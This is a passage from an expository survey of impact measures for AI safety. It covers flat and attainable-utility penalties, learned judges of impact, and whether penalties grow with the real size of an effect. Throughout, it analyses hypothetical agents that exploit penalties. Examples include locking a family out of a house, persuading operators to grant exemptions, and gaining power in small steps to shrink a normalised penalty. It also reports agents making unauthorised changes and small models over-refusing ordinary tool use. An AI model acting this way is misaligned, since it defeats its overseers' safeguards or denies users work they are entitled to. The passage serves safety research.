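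The only failure Shah concedes is that the idea behind the measure doesn't "click". The measure arguably also fails the requirements on size and irreversibility, since moving a chair gets the same penalty as demolishing a city. Shah counts these two as met because they are meant to keep the agent from taking large or irreversible actions, and this agent takes none. A designer could make the penalty vary by adding any other measure d, so that every active policy has an impact of 2 + d. Demolishing the city then gets a larger penalty than moving the chair, and the agent still does nothing. On a strict reading of the requirements this fails too, because the penalty grows with the damage but not in proportion to it. If d is 0.01 for moving the chair and 1 for damaging a wall, the damage to the wall is 100 times greater, but the penalties are 2.01 and 3.

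When Turner objected that the "click" was on the list for a reason, Shah replied that the flat penalty is arguably natural, since it treats any departure from inaction as an impact. Shah found it more natural than penalising an agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Shah did not mean this as a serious defence of the penalty. It plainly makes the agent useless, even if people can argue endlessly about whether the idea clicks.

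Lowering λ doesn't help, because every active plan gets the same penalty and no setting steers the agent towards a gentler one. At λ = 0.6, even a perfect plan has a total of −0.2, and the agent stays idle. At λ = 0.4, the same plan has a total of 0.2, and the agent picks whatever scores highest on the task, as it would without a penalty. If designers followed Turner's advice and slowly raised the agent's allowance, the agent would go straight from staying idle to acting as if there were no penalty.

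Turner judged that attainable utility preservation meets 16 of the requirements on the list, but usefulness is not on the list, so these judgments don't show whether an agent with that penalty would get any work done.

Shah suspected that the method in *Towards a New Impact Measure* might not leave an agent able to do anything useful, and one of its rules shows why. The method measures impact in units set by a reference action, so an agent could loosen its own limits by making that action more disruptive. To prevent this, Turner gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Task utility is at most 1, so the penalty outweighs anything the action could gain, as Shah's flat penalty does, but it applies only to some actions. Shah expected it to rule out about half of them, presumably because an arbitrary action is about as likely to raise the unit as to lower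 it. If each step of a plan had an even chance of being allowed, only one ten-step plan in 1,024 would be possible. Turner called this a great point but expected to be able to relax the method without making it unsafe, having worked on it for only two months and concentrated on ruling out bad behaviour.

### Wanted consequences that count as impact

People usually want a job done because of its consequences, and a value-free measure can count those consequences as impact. In the standard example, from Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues' *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an AI has to build a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should let the family move in, even though this changes their lives.

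Suppose the measure compares the future with the one in which the AI does nothing. The house adds 1 to the impact, and the family's new jobs, purchases and friendships add 4. If the AI builds the house but locks the family out, the impact is 1 plus perhaps 0.1 for the lock. The task reward is the same in both cases, because the house is standing, but the penalty is 3.9λ lower with the family locked out. For any λ above zero, the AI therefore prefers to keep them out. Taylor and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for large tasks such as curing cancer.

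They suggest using cause and effect. The family's better life results from the house being finished, whereas the neighbours' ruined homes result from how the AI built it. An AI with a causal model of the world could exempt everything that follows from reaching the goal and penalise the rest. This gets some cases wrong. If the house later collapses because its design is unsound, the rule would exempt the collapse, since it also follows from finishing the house. The rule would also penalise the AI for the money spent on bricks, since that spending does not follow from finishing the house. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar causal rule to stop an agent from undoing its own results, but only for tasks with a definite finished state. They leave open how it would work for a task that earns reward continuously.

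A more extreme example shows how much such an exemption could allow. If an AI has to paint every car pink, owners will gasp when they see their cars, and nobody wants the AI to prevent this by tampering with their eyesight. But the AI might use paint made of tiny self-replicating machines that go on to consume everything around them, which also follows from the cars being pink.

One might separate the two cases without mentioning values by allowing the AI to cause only the typical consequences of its task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, and very few destroy the surroundings. This approach would need a precise definition of "most ways". Typical consequences can also be undesirable. If the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, people want the AI to release as little radioactivity as it can, even if most ways of shutting one down would release more.

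Value-free measures can also fail to distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. To protect the environment, its designers add a penalty on the mass of waste, compared with a plant that isn't running. Several reactions make the product, and the penalty treats equal masses of their waste the same, even though some give off harmless gases such as oxygen and others give off poisons.

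Suppose two reactions each earn 100 points, but one releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 8 tonnes of poison. If the penalty is λ points per tonne, their totals are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 8λ. The AI therefore chooses the poison at any λ between 0 and 12.5, and above that it keeps the plant shut. If both reactions released 8 tonnes, they would get the same penalty and the choice would be arbitrary.

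Mass is a crude measure, and a better one might track the uses a river loses when it is poisoned. But whether a substance is a poison depends on the bodies exposed to it. A plant run entirely by machines could pursue many goals just as well beside a dead river. Attainable utility can include this information, because designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about. But Lindner and colleagues point out that designers could make mistakes in those goals just as they do in an ordinary reward, and that nobody has settled how to choose them.

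Some side effects are good. If the AI in the chemical plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, people would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Lindner and colleagues accept that such benefits may be rare. Losing them is also a much smaller problem than locking the family out, because a designer who fears a catastrophe can do without unexpected benefits but still needs the job to serve its purpose.

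Paul Christiano doubts that the measure would help with the jobs that matter most. He wants AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI. He thinks the most likely disaster is a gradual one, in which the world changes faster and faster, people understand less and less of it, and they come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer choose their own future. A good future would also contain enormous changes, and it is unclear in what sense the bad one involves more objective impact. Turner replied that limiting each AI to a small impact would slow this process, and that low-impact AIs might answer technical questions that help people develop safer designs. This would give people more time, but Christiano's larger jobs would still need an AI that can change a great deal.

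### Exemptions and questions for the operators

One way to keep a measure mostly value-free is to list the few consequences that people want and penalise all others. For a cancer cure, the list might allow patients to notice that they feel better, and more people to be alive and using resources. This brings in some human values, but far fewer than a complete account of them would. It could suit an AI with one bounded job, whose operators can think through the results they want.

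The entries must describe results without exempting everything those results cause. "Owners see that their cars are pink" keeps the penalty on the self-replicating paint, while "anything caused by the cars being pink" would exempt it. An AI that works on many tasks might also try to persuade its operators to exempt something by mistake, since that would lower its future penalties.

The operators could instead use the measure to decide what to look at. The AI would present its plan with the effects in order of size, and people would judge which ones they want. Lindner and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which the AI asks its designer for feedback when the penalty is high, especially if the task reward and the penalty conflict. The AI in the house example would report that a family is about to move in, and the operator would approve.

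This eases the three-way conflict, because people supply the values and a false alarm takes up their time without blocking the plan. The measure must still put every dangerous effect near the top of the list. In an argument with Christiano over how much checking people can do, Yudkowsky imagined ten reviewers who could each make four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. Together they could make 440 checks a day, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th. In the chemical plant, a list ordered by mass would put 10 tonnes of oxygen above 8 tonnes of poison. This does no harm when the list has only two entries, but in a list of thousands, ordering by mass could put the poison too low for reviewers to reach.

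### Protecting abilities instead of outcomes

Turner responds to the AlphaGo example by arguing that an impact measure should protect people's ability to pursue their goals rather than any particular outcome. A low-impact AI could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, if only by switching it off. Turner considers the measure successful if people can recover from whatever the AI does.

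This works well for the pink cars. *Towards a New Impact Measure* rates painting cars pink as low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars as high impact, because little else would then be possible. The same reasoning would penalise paint that consumes its surroundings but not the owners' gasping, without any list of exemptions.

It works less well for goals that a single event can ruin. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that people may want never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, which is a goal of the same form as never losing to a machine at Go. Turner conceded that the method does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations but regarded this as a separate problem. Turner also doubted that people have goals of this form, since they would then have to conclude, on learning of one past instance, that the universe was partly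 ruined forever. Dai answered that a superintelligent AI could cause far worse suffering than any so far, so there would still be a great deal to lose.

Dai also worried about extortion, because a threat to create suffering might require very little physical change. Turner expected the measure to penalise this, since a successful threat would give the AI power and a threat that was discovered would probably get it switched off. Even if Turner is right, "safe" here means only that people can recover, so a safe measure could still allow some terrible things.

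Shah objects that if the measure penalises any change in what people can achieve, the AI will never help them. A family can do more with a house than without one, so moving in would count as impact. Penalising only losses would solve this, but Turner and colleagues also penalise gains to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Turner's formula uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's, and Shah expects the same problem to the extent that the two are alike.

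Turner replies that people's approval affects the penalty. People tend to switch off an AI whose behaviour they dislike, and once it is off it can achieve almost nothing. The measure therefore heavily penalises actions likely to provoke them, but not actions they welcome. The AI's forecast of their reactions would bring in information about what they want, although nobody has written any values into the formula.

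Shah thought this could capture much of what was missing, but not all of it. An AI might know that people wanted it to stop an approaching asteroid and still be unable to do so within its limits. And if the method relies mostly on approval, Shah would call it a way of learning values, not an impact measure. Turner answered that it takes no learned values as an input. That is true of the formula, but the protection then depends on the AI predicting people correctly and on people noticing what it does, since they can't disapprove of something like a poison that nobody detects.

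Turner thought it was far too early to call the problem impossible, because people had made similar predictions about earlier obstacles that were later overcome. Turner added that nobody had named a goal the method could not achieve in a low-impact way. Shah tentatively suggested one, designing a robot to care for elderly people. The design might also help people build a dangerous AI, so a measure strict enough to prevent that might have to block the design too. If the measure allowed the design, Shah expected it to also allow some other combination of goal and plan that would cause a catastrophe. Neither could settle the disagreement by argument, because it depends on what a very capable agent would do under a formula that nobody can yet run at that scale.

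### When a penalty makes a good goal worse

Abram Demski disputes the idea that even an imperfect penalty is worth adding because it can only make an agent more cautious. A perfect measure would improve a flawed goal, and adding it to a perfect goal would cause an acceptable loss of performance. But if the measure is slightly wrong, the agent may end up with a worse goal than before, because it now also searches for ways to lower the penalty. Demski thinks a safety measure should not carry this risk.

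The house is an example of this. Without a penalty, an AI that only had to build the house would have no reason to keep the family out, but even a very small λ would give it one.

A penalty can also remove good behaviour that an agent shows only by accident. For example, a penalty stopped Tong and colleagues' agent from breaking the vat, which would have freed the person inside.

How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. If an agent would otherwise strip the planet to make paperclips, even a flawed penalty is probably an improvement, because there is little good behaviour for it to block. The penalty could block much more good behaviour in an agent whose goal is nearly right, and designers may not know which kind of agent they have built.

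Demski prefers mild optimisation as a backup for an imperfect goal, meaning an agent that doesn't search so hard for the best possible score. Taylor and colleagues describe one version, the quantiliser, which ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Suppose one in a million of its possible actions is disastrous. Even if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is only 1 in 10,000, whereas an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action might pick one every time.

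Demski admits that such an agent could cause a catastrophe through negligence, which a low-impact agent would work hard to avoid, but considers negligence the easier problem to solve. The quantiliser also involves a conflict between safety and usefulness. Its designers need a range of actions in which a random choice is safe and the top 1% are still good enough to do the job. Taylor and colleagues call finding such a range the main difficulty.

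## The case for learning from people what counts as impact

If designers can't define impact without knowing what people care about, they could have the agent learn from people what counts as impact. Naiff and Goel borrow an example from Armstrong in which an AI realises that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. A purely physical measure would treat killing every human as trivial compared with displacing all that mass. Almost anyone would call the killing the larger impact, so an agent that could predict people's answers would avoid this mistake.

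Yudkowsky's article *Low impact* contrasts a general rule to have fewer side effects, which might have a simple core, with a long list of particular effects to avoid. In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that nobody would need the list, because an agent could avoid any change that it predicts a person would call problematic if asked.

If this agent were told to paint every car pink, it would treat the instruction as evidence about which steps its user would approve. The user would presumably accept the use of ordinary paint, even if it startled some owners, but not self-replicating paint. If the agent were building the house for the homeless family, the user would let the family move in but would object to locking them out.

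### From big changes to important ones

Recognising which changes are important may be too hard for a learner, since importance depends on everything people value. Christiano argues that an agent that can only recognise big changes should still do at least as well as one with a hand-written measure of a change's size.

Suppose 1% of big changes are important. An agent that knows only this can predict, for each big change it might make, a 1% chance that a person would object. A reasonable learner will predict at least this well, because it can always fall back on this rule. If it then acts sensibly on its predictions, it should behave at least as well as an agent that was taught to measure impact and then told to avoid or flag large impacts.

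Even a 1% chance that a big change is important can change what the agent does. The robot earns 45 points by breaking the vase and 43 by going round it. If breaking the vase is a big change, and an important change does 500 points of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 500 = 5 points. The short path then earns the robot 40 points, so it takes the detour. Predicting this harm has the same effect as an impact penalty with λ = 5 and an impact of 1 for each big change.

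The agent can also improve on the rule. Suppose there are 1,000 big changes, 10 of them important, and nine of those 10 are among the 100 changes that are hard to undo. An agent that learns this can predict a 9% chance of an objection for each of the 100 and about 0.1% for each of the other 900. Its total squared error, a standard score for predictions (lower is better), falls from 9.9 to about 9.2. It can then do many big but harmless things that a penalty on size alone would discourage.

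A poor predictor would be unsure about many changes. Christiano thought that an agent could still behave well if it responded to this uncertainty in the right way, presumably by leaving those changes alone or asking about them. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check enough of the resulting questions. The agent must also be unsure when its prediction is likely to be wrong, since it would neither act cautiously nor ask if it were confident in a wrong prediction.

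Christiano had practical reasons too. Learning has a much better record in AI than working things out by hand, and a learned predictor fits easily into existing systems, whereas he thought a hand-written measure would require big changes in how people build AI. He also thought that treating the problem as a learning task would turn a vague philosophical question into a precise technical one, so researchers could find out which parts are hard before trying to solve any by hand.

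### A concept nobody has inspected

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been assuming an explicit list. He worried that teaching an agent the whole category of things to avoid would fail. The agent might fit all its examples and still learn a peculiar concept that differs from what people meant. He compared this to how the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. The difference in concepts might show only when the agent gained new options, and by then its planner would be searching for plans that seem to have little impact.

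Suppose a household robot learns from people's complaints, and every important change in its training involved something breaking loudly. "Loud" then predicts complaints better than "big" does, so a learner that aims for accuracy will rely on it. The robot later learns some chemistry and finds a plan that would contaminate the water supply. The plan makes no noise, so the robot expects no objection, although the simpler rule that people object to big changes would probably have flagged the plan. Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out, because a learner that beats the simple rule in training can still do worse than the rule in a new situation.

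Christiano had himself asked whether Yudkowsky feared that an agent would choose a strategy that scored better than the cautious one in simple environments but generalised worse. He was thinking mainly of generalisation to a smarter agent, whose cleverer plans might include some effort to look low-impact.

A learned concept of impact can also change when the agent's beliefs about the world change. Naiff and Goel point out that this happens to people. Someone who loses their religious faith, for example, may stop regarding private blasphemy as grave. As an agent learns more physics, its concept of impact might change in the same way.

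Yudkowsky proposes understanding the concept first. If low impact has a core that people can state, they can compare it with what the agent has learned and be more confident about how the agent will treat new options. He also expected the first real systems to be limited, with designers who would not want to make them so intelligent that all such learning could be taken for granted. Working explicitly on low impact as part of machine learning might then improve the odds that these systems have it.

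This remedy needs a core that people can understand, and the problems with the existing formulas are a reason to doubt that one exists. Christiano doubted it, but he agreed that it is worth thinking about what kind of measure an agent would learn and how that measure would generalise. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky might end up picturing much the same agent. They disagreed more about how well people must understand a safety system before relying on it. Yudkowsky thought that relying on a powerful system whose safety depends on a generalisation nobody fully understands would almost inevitably end in disaster.

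### Why impact may be easier to learn than values

Turner objected that an impact measure based on learned values would fail if the agent learned those values wrongly. Naiff and Goel accept that an agent that fully understood human values would need no separate impact measure. But they think impact may be easier to learn than the rest of people's values, so an agent could get it right even if it had learned the rest badly.

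One reason to learn an impact measure from people is that many errors in it do no harm. Suppose the agent may carry out only plans with an estimated impact below 1. If a plan has a true impact of 500 and the agent estimates 80, the error is huge but the agent still rejects the plan. If the true impact is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.2, the agent rejects a harmless plan, which makes it somewhat less useful. The measure therefore has to be accurate mainly near the low-impact region. An agent that maximises a learned score for how good things are has no such margin for error, because it seeks out the highest estimates, including those that are high by mistake.

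The dangerous error is an estimate of 0.5 for a plan whose true impact is 500. One such plan is enough to cause a catastrophe, and an agent that searches hard for permitted plans may find it. So the measure can be very inaccurate about how bad a catastrophe is, but it must score every catastrophe above the limit.

The learner can also use features of the world that people don't care about for their own sake. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon. Most people would count its disappearance as a very large impact because it would change so many things they do care about. A learned measure could track the moon without anyone explaining those connections.

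Naiff and Goel require that whenever such a stand-in changes a lot, something people care about also changes a lot. This prevents false alarms but not missed harms. If the moon disappeared, something would be badly wrong, but an AI could poison every river on Earth without affecting the moon. To catch all serious harms, designers would need enough stand-ins that at least one changes whenever something important does.

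Their last reason is that people probably agree more about how large an event is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event, though they would have disagreed completely about whether it was good. An AI that serves many people could therefore learn one measure of impact without first settling their moral disagreements.

Where people do disagree about size, Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule. If d_A and d_B are the impacts that two people assign to the same action, the combined measure is

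d = max(d_A, d_B)

When more people give estimates, the measure takes the highest one. Suppose three neighbours rate two jobs for a gardening robot on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Job | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the fence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Fell the old tree | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 8 |

If the robot may do anything with an impact of up to 5, it can cut down the tree if we use the average estimate, but not if we use the highest. Cal's children may have a treehouse in it. The other two people don't have to know this, and nobody has to decide whether the treehouse matters more than Ben's wish for sunlight.

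The rule works well when people overlook different harms. If five people each independently have a 20% chance of overlooking a harm, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The rule gives no protection if they all overlook the harm for the same reason, for example because the agent can foresee an effect that none of them can.

It also makes the agent less useful as the group grows. If each person has a 1% chance of giving a harmless action a very high number, a group of 300 will block that action about 95% of the time. Everyone must also use the scale in roughly the same way, or a person who rates everything a 9 will decide every case. The same rule could combine a learned measure with a hand-written one, so that a plan must pass both. This would catch the silent poisoning if the hand-written measure detected it, but a false alarm from either measure would block a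 harmless plan.

### Training a judge of impact

Naiff and Goel suggest building a learned measure with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what a model does and training moves it towards the behaviour they rate highly. Here people would rate the impact of the model's actions late in training, when it already knows a good deal about the world and can connect an action with its results. The ratings could train a separate classifier, used only to judge impact, without changing the model's knowledge of the world. Otherwise that knowledge could shift during training and alter the concept of impact being learned.

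Naiff and Goel also want the ratings to cover impact separately from value. Suppose an AI believes that a person might commit a crime and considers restraining them. The value of doing so is debatable and perhaps slightly positive, but the impact is high. An agent that considered only its estimate of value might go ahead. Naiff and Goel want the agent to avoid actions that combine high impact with low or very uncertain value, much as an investor avoids a large risk for a small expected return.

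In 2023, Naiff and Goel cited ChatGPT as an early example of this approach. Its designers had trained it to decline some kinds of conversation, such as acting as a romantic partner, which is a form of doing nothing. Users found many ways round these limits. Naiff and Goel hoped that general training against high-impact behaviour would be harder to get round than training on one topic at a time. They also warned that a model might learn to manipulate the check and exploit its errors.

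### Learned caution in agents that use tools

Experiments from 2026 bear on Yudkowsky's worry about generalisation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes small language models trained to use 18 office tools. The researchers declared an effect for each tool, such as reading data, making a change that someone can correct later, or making an irreversible change. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The model should propose an irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm before taking it.

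Training raised the task success of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 99% on tasks like those it had practised, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never used. Its caution carried over only partly. A model that hadn't seen the declared effects learned to ask based on the names of particular tools, and it asked much less often with unfamiliar ones, such as those for placing or cancelling an order. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

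This resembles the robot that learned "loud" instead of "important". The models are small, though, and a larger one might learn the general idea. The experiment also measured whether a model asks before acting, and a model could predict an objection correctly and still fail to ask.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Public training datasets contain many standard refusals, which taught a small model not to use its tools at all. Its accuracy on one part of a standard tool-use test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, then rose to 84.8% after the researchers filtered out the refusals.

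Christiano's proposal depends on agents holding back when they can't tell what a person would mind, and current agents are especially bad at this. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the 11 models made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, compared with an average of 8.4% in other kinds of task. Rates also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that met their goals about equally often, so an agent's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it respects the user's limits.

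In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared two sets of labels for how reversible an action is. With help from AI, they sorted 536 tools into five classes, from actions that only read data to actions such as sending content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and settled on a rating for 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. His rating matched the original class for 75 of the 148 tools (51%), was higher for 67 and was lower for six. Because both sets of labels relied on AI and no independent person rated the tools, the 51% measures agreement between the two sets, not accuracy.

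The original labels put 31 of the sampled tools in the class for changes that the agent can undo exactly, while the review put only two there. Some of the mismatches were about whether it matters that people might see a change before the agent reverses it, and others were about who has to be able to reverse it. Raters need precise instructions about reversibility before a model can learn a single concept from their labels.

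Designers can check some of these labels by experiment instead of asking for more opinions. Waghmare and Sufi ran several tools and then tried to undo the effects. Saving a set of changes in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, was supposed to be exactly reversible, but the documented method failed to restore everything if a merge of two versions was in progress. Restoring an old copy of a file brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had added since. A test can detect this loss, but a person still has to judge how much it matters.

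A judge of impact also has to know what the agent did earlier. An agent that has just read private data could leak it through the address of a web page it opens, even though opening a page looks harmless. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded runs of an AI agent, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based on whether each action reads or changes data would have required approval for that action in 18 of the 29. A rule that also considered what the agent had already read would have required it in all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The improvement came entirely from treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak.

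In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner quotes Christiano's fear of a gradual disaster, which even a judge that remembers everything might miss. People who come to rely on AI one step at a time might approve of every step, so an agent that predicted their answers perfectly would find nothing to avoid.

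## Does the penalty grow with the real size of the effect?

An impact measure has to give larger effects larger penalties, whether designers write it by hand or train it on people's judgments. Otherwise an agent may accept a disaster as readily as a scratch. This is easy to check when the effect is broken vases, because anyone can count them.

### One vase or ten

Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them. It starts in a room with ten whole vases and breaks k of them. The baseline is the room with all ten whole. We ignore the robot's position and discounting. The calculations are ours, not taken from the papers that proposed the measures.

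Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. The robot can reach all of them at the start, and each breakage halves the number it can still reach. Unreachability checks only whether the robot could restore the baseline, so it is 1 however many vases are broken, as long as at least one is. Relative reachability is the share of states the robot has lost, or 1 − 2⁻ᵏ after k breakages.

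Attainable utility depends on the auxiliary goals. If there is one goal per vase, worth 1 while that vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, the measure is k/10, or k/n in a room with n vases. Turner and colleagues used random goals on their grids, each giving every state a random score between 0 and 1. A robot pursuing such a goal heads for the highest-scoring state it can still reach. With N reachable states, the highest score averages N/(N + 1), so halving N from 1,024 to 512 lowers it by about 0.001.

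| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one goal per vase | Attainable utility, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.5 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase but soon levels off, and this can change what the robot does. Suppose some of the vases stand on its path, and it loses 2 points for each one it walks around. With λ = 10, breaking a single vase saves 2 points and brings a penalty of 5, so the robot goes around. With five vases in the way, breaking them all saves 10 points and brings a penalty of 9.7, so the robot breaks them, though it would still go around four.

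Random goals have the opposite fault. The penalty is almost zero for breaking the first vase and 0.17 for the tenth, so λ would have to be above 2,000 before the robot took a two-point detour to avoid breaking the first one. Random goals worked well in Turner and colleagues' grids, which had only dozens of states.

The penalty is proportional to the size of the effect only when there is one goal per vase, and this works because the designer has already listed the vases. This method also counts a jam jar the same as an heirloom unless someone gives them different weights. Each object counts for less as the list gets longer. In a house with 1,000 listed objects, breaking one has an impact of 0.001, so λ has to grow with the list.

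Taking the logarithm of the number of reachable states also gives a straight line, because each breakage then removes exactly one bit. This is close to empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment, but they point out that this ignores which states the agent has lost. If an agent destroys a vase and gains an unrelated option, its empowerment could stay the same and it would receive no penalty.

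The baseline also affects the count. With one-step inaction, unreachability is 1 at every step on which something breaks. A robot that breaks ten vases one at a time therefore gets a total penalty of 10, but one that tips over a shelf holding all ten in a single step gets a penalty of 1.

### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this weakness on the grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right. The agent can push it back, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box. It can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so undiscounted unreachability is 1 in both cases.

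If we count that penalty once, the two paths earn 45 − λ and 43 − λ, and the agent prefers the corner at every λ. In the experiments, unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, even at the best of eight values of λ, which is no better than an agent without a penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the perfect score of 1. Both penalise the corner more heavily than the other path because it rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

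To pass this test, a measure only has to rank two effects correctly. Relative reachability does that, but it would let the robot break five vases to save 10 points. An agent often has to weigh several small harms against one large one, or a large harm against a large reward, so it also matters whether the penalties are in proportion to the harms.

### Changing everything for almost nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-variable formula has a different problem. It groups possible worlds into cells by their readings for variables such as air pressure and share prices. The penalty R is the largest change in the probability of any single cell.

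Suppose that without the AI there are N equally likely cells. With the AI, none of these can occur, and N other cells are equally likely instead. Each cell's probability has changed by only 1/N, so by our calculation R is 1/N. With 1,000 cells, R is 0.001, the same as for the quiet AI in the earlier example that moved one cell from 25% to 25.1%. If λ is 100 and the task reward has a ceiling of 1, the penalty for replacing the whole future is 0.1, which the agent would accept to earn its reward.

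Adding more variables can make this worse, because when the probability is spread over a huge number of cells, no single cell's probability can fall by much. Even 100 independent yes-or-no readings produce about 10³⁰ cells. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, which would give more cells than particles in the reachable universe. They count this as a strength, because an AI looking for a loophole would have to satisfy all the constraints at once.

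The formula does catch an AI that forces the world into one particular cell, since R is then close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mainly want to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes, because an AI already in control could set the readings to whatever it liked. The penalty can give this warning without being proportional to the size of the effect, but it might miss an AI that took over and left the details to chance.

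The paper suggests that softer versions of the formula could work. One is to add up the changes over all the cells and halve the total, which gives 1 when the whole future is replaced. But it can also give 1 for a trivial change. If the AI makes a county's electricity use one notch higher than it could otherwise have been, all the probability moves into new cells, and the formula ignores how similar those cells are to the old ones.

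Naiff and Goel's measure avoids this by comparing the readings themselves and taking the expected size of the largest change in any one of them. A one-notch change then counts as one notch. But if each vase in the room is a separate reading, the largest change is 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or all ten.

Adding the changes together would count every broken vase. But it would also require a common scale for changes in the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. Physics doesn't provide one, so someone has to decide how large a change in pressure counts as much as a given fall in prices.

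### When every action gets the top score

A measure is saturated when almost any action gets the highest possible score. A measure that counts affected particles is saturated because every action affects all of them, as Yudkowsky's examples of the one-gram weight and the sneeze show.

Measuring how far things move, instead of counting how many move, doesn't help for long in a world with chaotic systems such as the weather. Suppose a disturbance in the air doubles every day until it reaches a billion units, when the weather is as different as it can be from what it would have been. An explosion that starts at 1,000 units reaches that limit in about 20 days and a sneeze that starts at 1 unit reaches it in about 30, so after a month the two have the same measured impact.

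Saturation also means, as Yudkowsky notes, that an agent bound to rearrange the atmosphere anyway gets no extra penalty for rearranging it into a hurricane at a place of its choosing.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only changes someone could predict beforehand should count, as in their example of the voter's breakfast. Suppose the chance of a hurricane in Miami next September is 2%. A sneeze will change the weather by then, but nobody can predict how, so the chance is still 2% and the sneeze adds nothing to the penalty. An agent that knows how to steer a storm to Miami might raise the chance to 90%, which would add 0.88 to the penalty.

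On this view, an AI's limited ability to predict events is helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that when an AI has trouble predicting an event, its estimates with and without itself will tend to be close. Accidental effects then mostly cancel out, while deliberate effects remain, since the AI has to foresee them in order to plan them. Naiff and Goel also restrict impact to what an agent can predict.

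Yudkowsky worries that this confuses what the agent knows with what happens in the world, and asks whether an agent may release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. The answer depends on what the measure tracks. Suppose the poison will kill ten of a town's 10,000 residents and nobody can tell which ten. Each resident's chance of dying rises by 0.1 percentage points, so a measure based on the largest change to any one person's prospects gives 0.001. A measure that includes the number of deaths in the town registers ten more deaths than expected.

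The agent can foresee the total, though not the names. Restricting the measure to foreseeable effects is therefore safe only if it includes such totals, and designers would have to think of the relevant ones in advance. A poison might instead lower the intelligence of children not yet born, or kill an insect that pollinates a crop.

### A foreseeable effect that nobody minds

Some effects are large and easy to foresee but don't matter to anyone, such as the slow shift in the planets' orbits that Naiff and Goel call the orbit imbalance problem.

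A physical measure of impact can be a poor guide to the real size of an effect. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all the people on it together have a mass of about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms. If impact is mass multiplied by distance moved, then shifting the Earth by one metre counts as 6 × 10²⁴, while carrying every human being 10,000 kilometres counts as 4 × 10¹⁸, about a millionth as much. An agent with this measure would have a reason to kill everyone if that helped it reverse a one-metre shift of the Earth.

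The measure here is proportional to displacement, and neither saturation nor chaos distorts it. It goes wrong because it tracks a different quantity from the one people have in mind when they call an effect large. Naiff and Goel also consider describing the world in terms of large objects such as animals, mountains and planets, but this doesn't help, since planets are among the objects.

Measures based on abilities handle the orbits better, partly because they discount the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.996 and one step per day, an effect that begins ten years from now keeps less than a millionth of its weight, and one that begins in a billion years keeps practically none. But the harm from a poison that takes ten years to kill would be discounted just as heavily as any other effect ten years away. A designer could use a discount factor closer to 1, but would then have to decide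 how far ahead the agent should look.

### A penalty that weakens as the agent gains power

Attainable utility needs a scale as well. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner divides by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing on this step. With a single auxiliary goal, the penalty is

λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)| / Q(s, nothing)

where Q is the value of an action for that goal. This removes the units, but as the agent gains power the number on the bottom grows and the penalty for any given gain shrinks. If an agent could earn 10 points by doing nothing now and 15 after some action, the action has an impact of 0.5. Once the agent could earn 1,000 points anyway, a further gain of 5 has an impact of 0.005.

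An agent could exploit this by gaining power gradually. A thousandfold increase in its attainable score, from 10 points to 10,000, has an impact of 999 if it happens in one step. If the agent instead raises the score by 10% a step, each step has an impact of 0.1, and the score passes 10,000 after 73 steps, for a total impact of 7.3. These figures are ours, but Turner recognised the fault, that the division weakens the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful.

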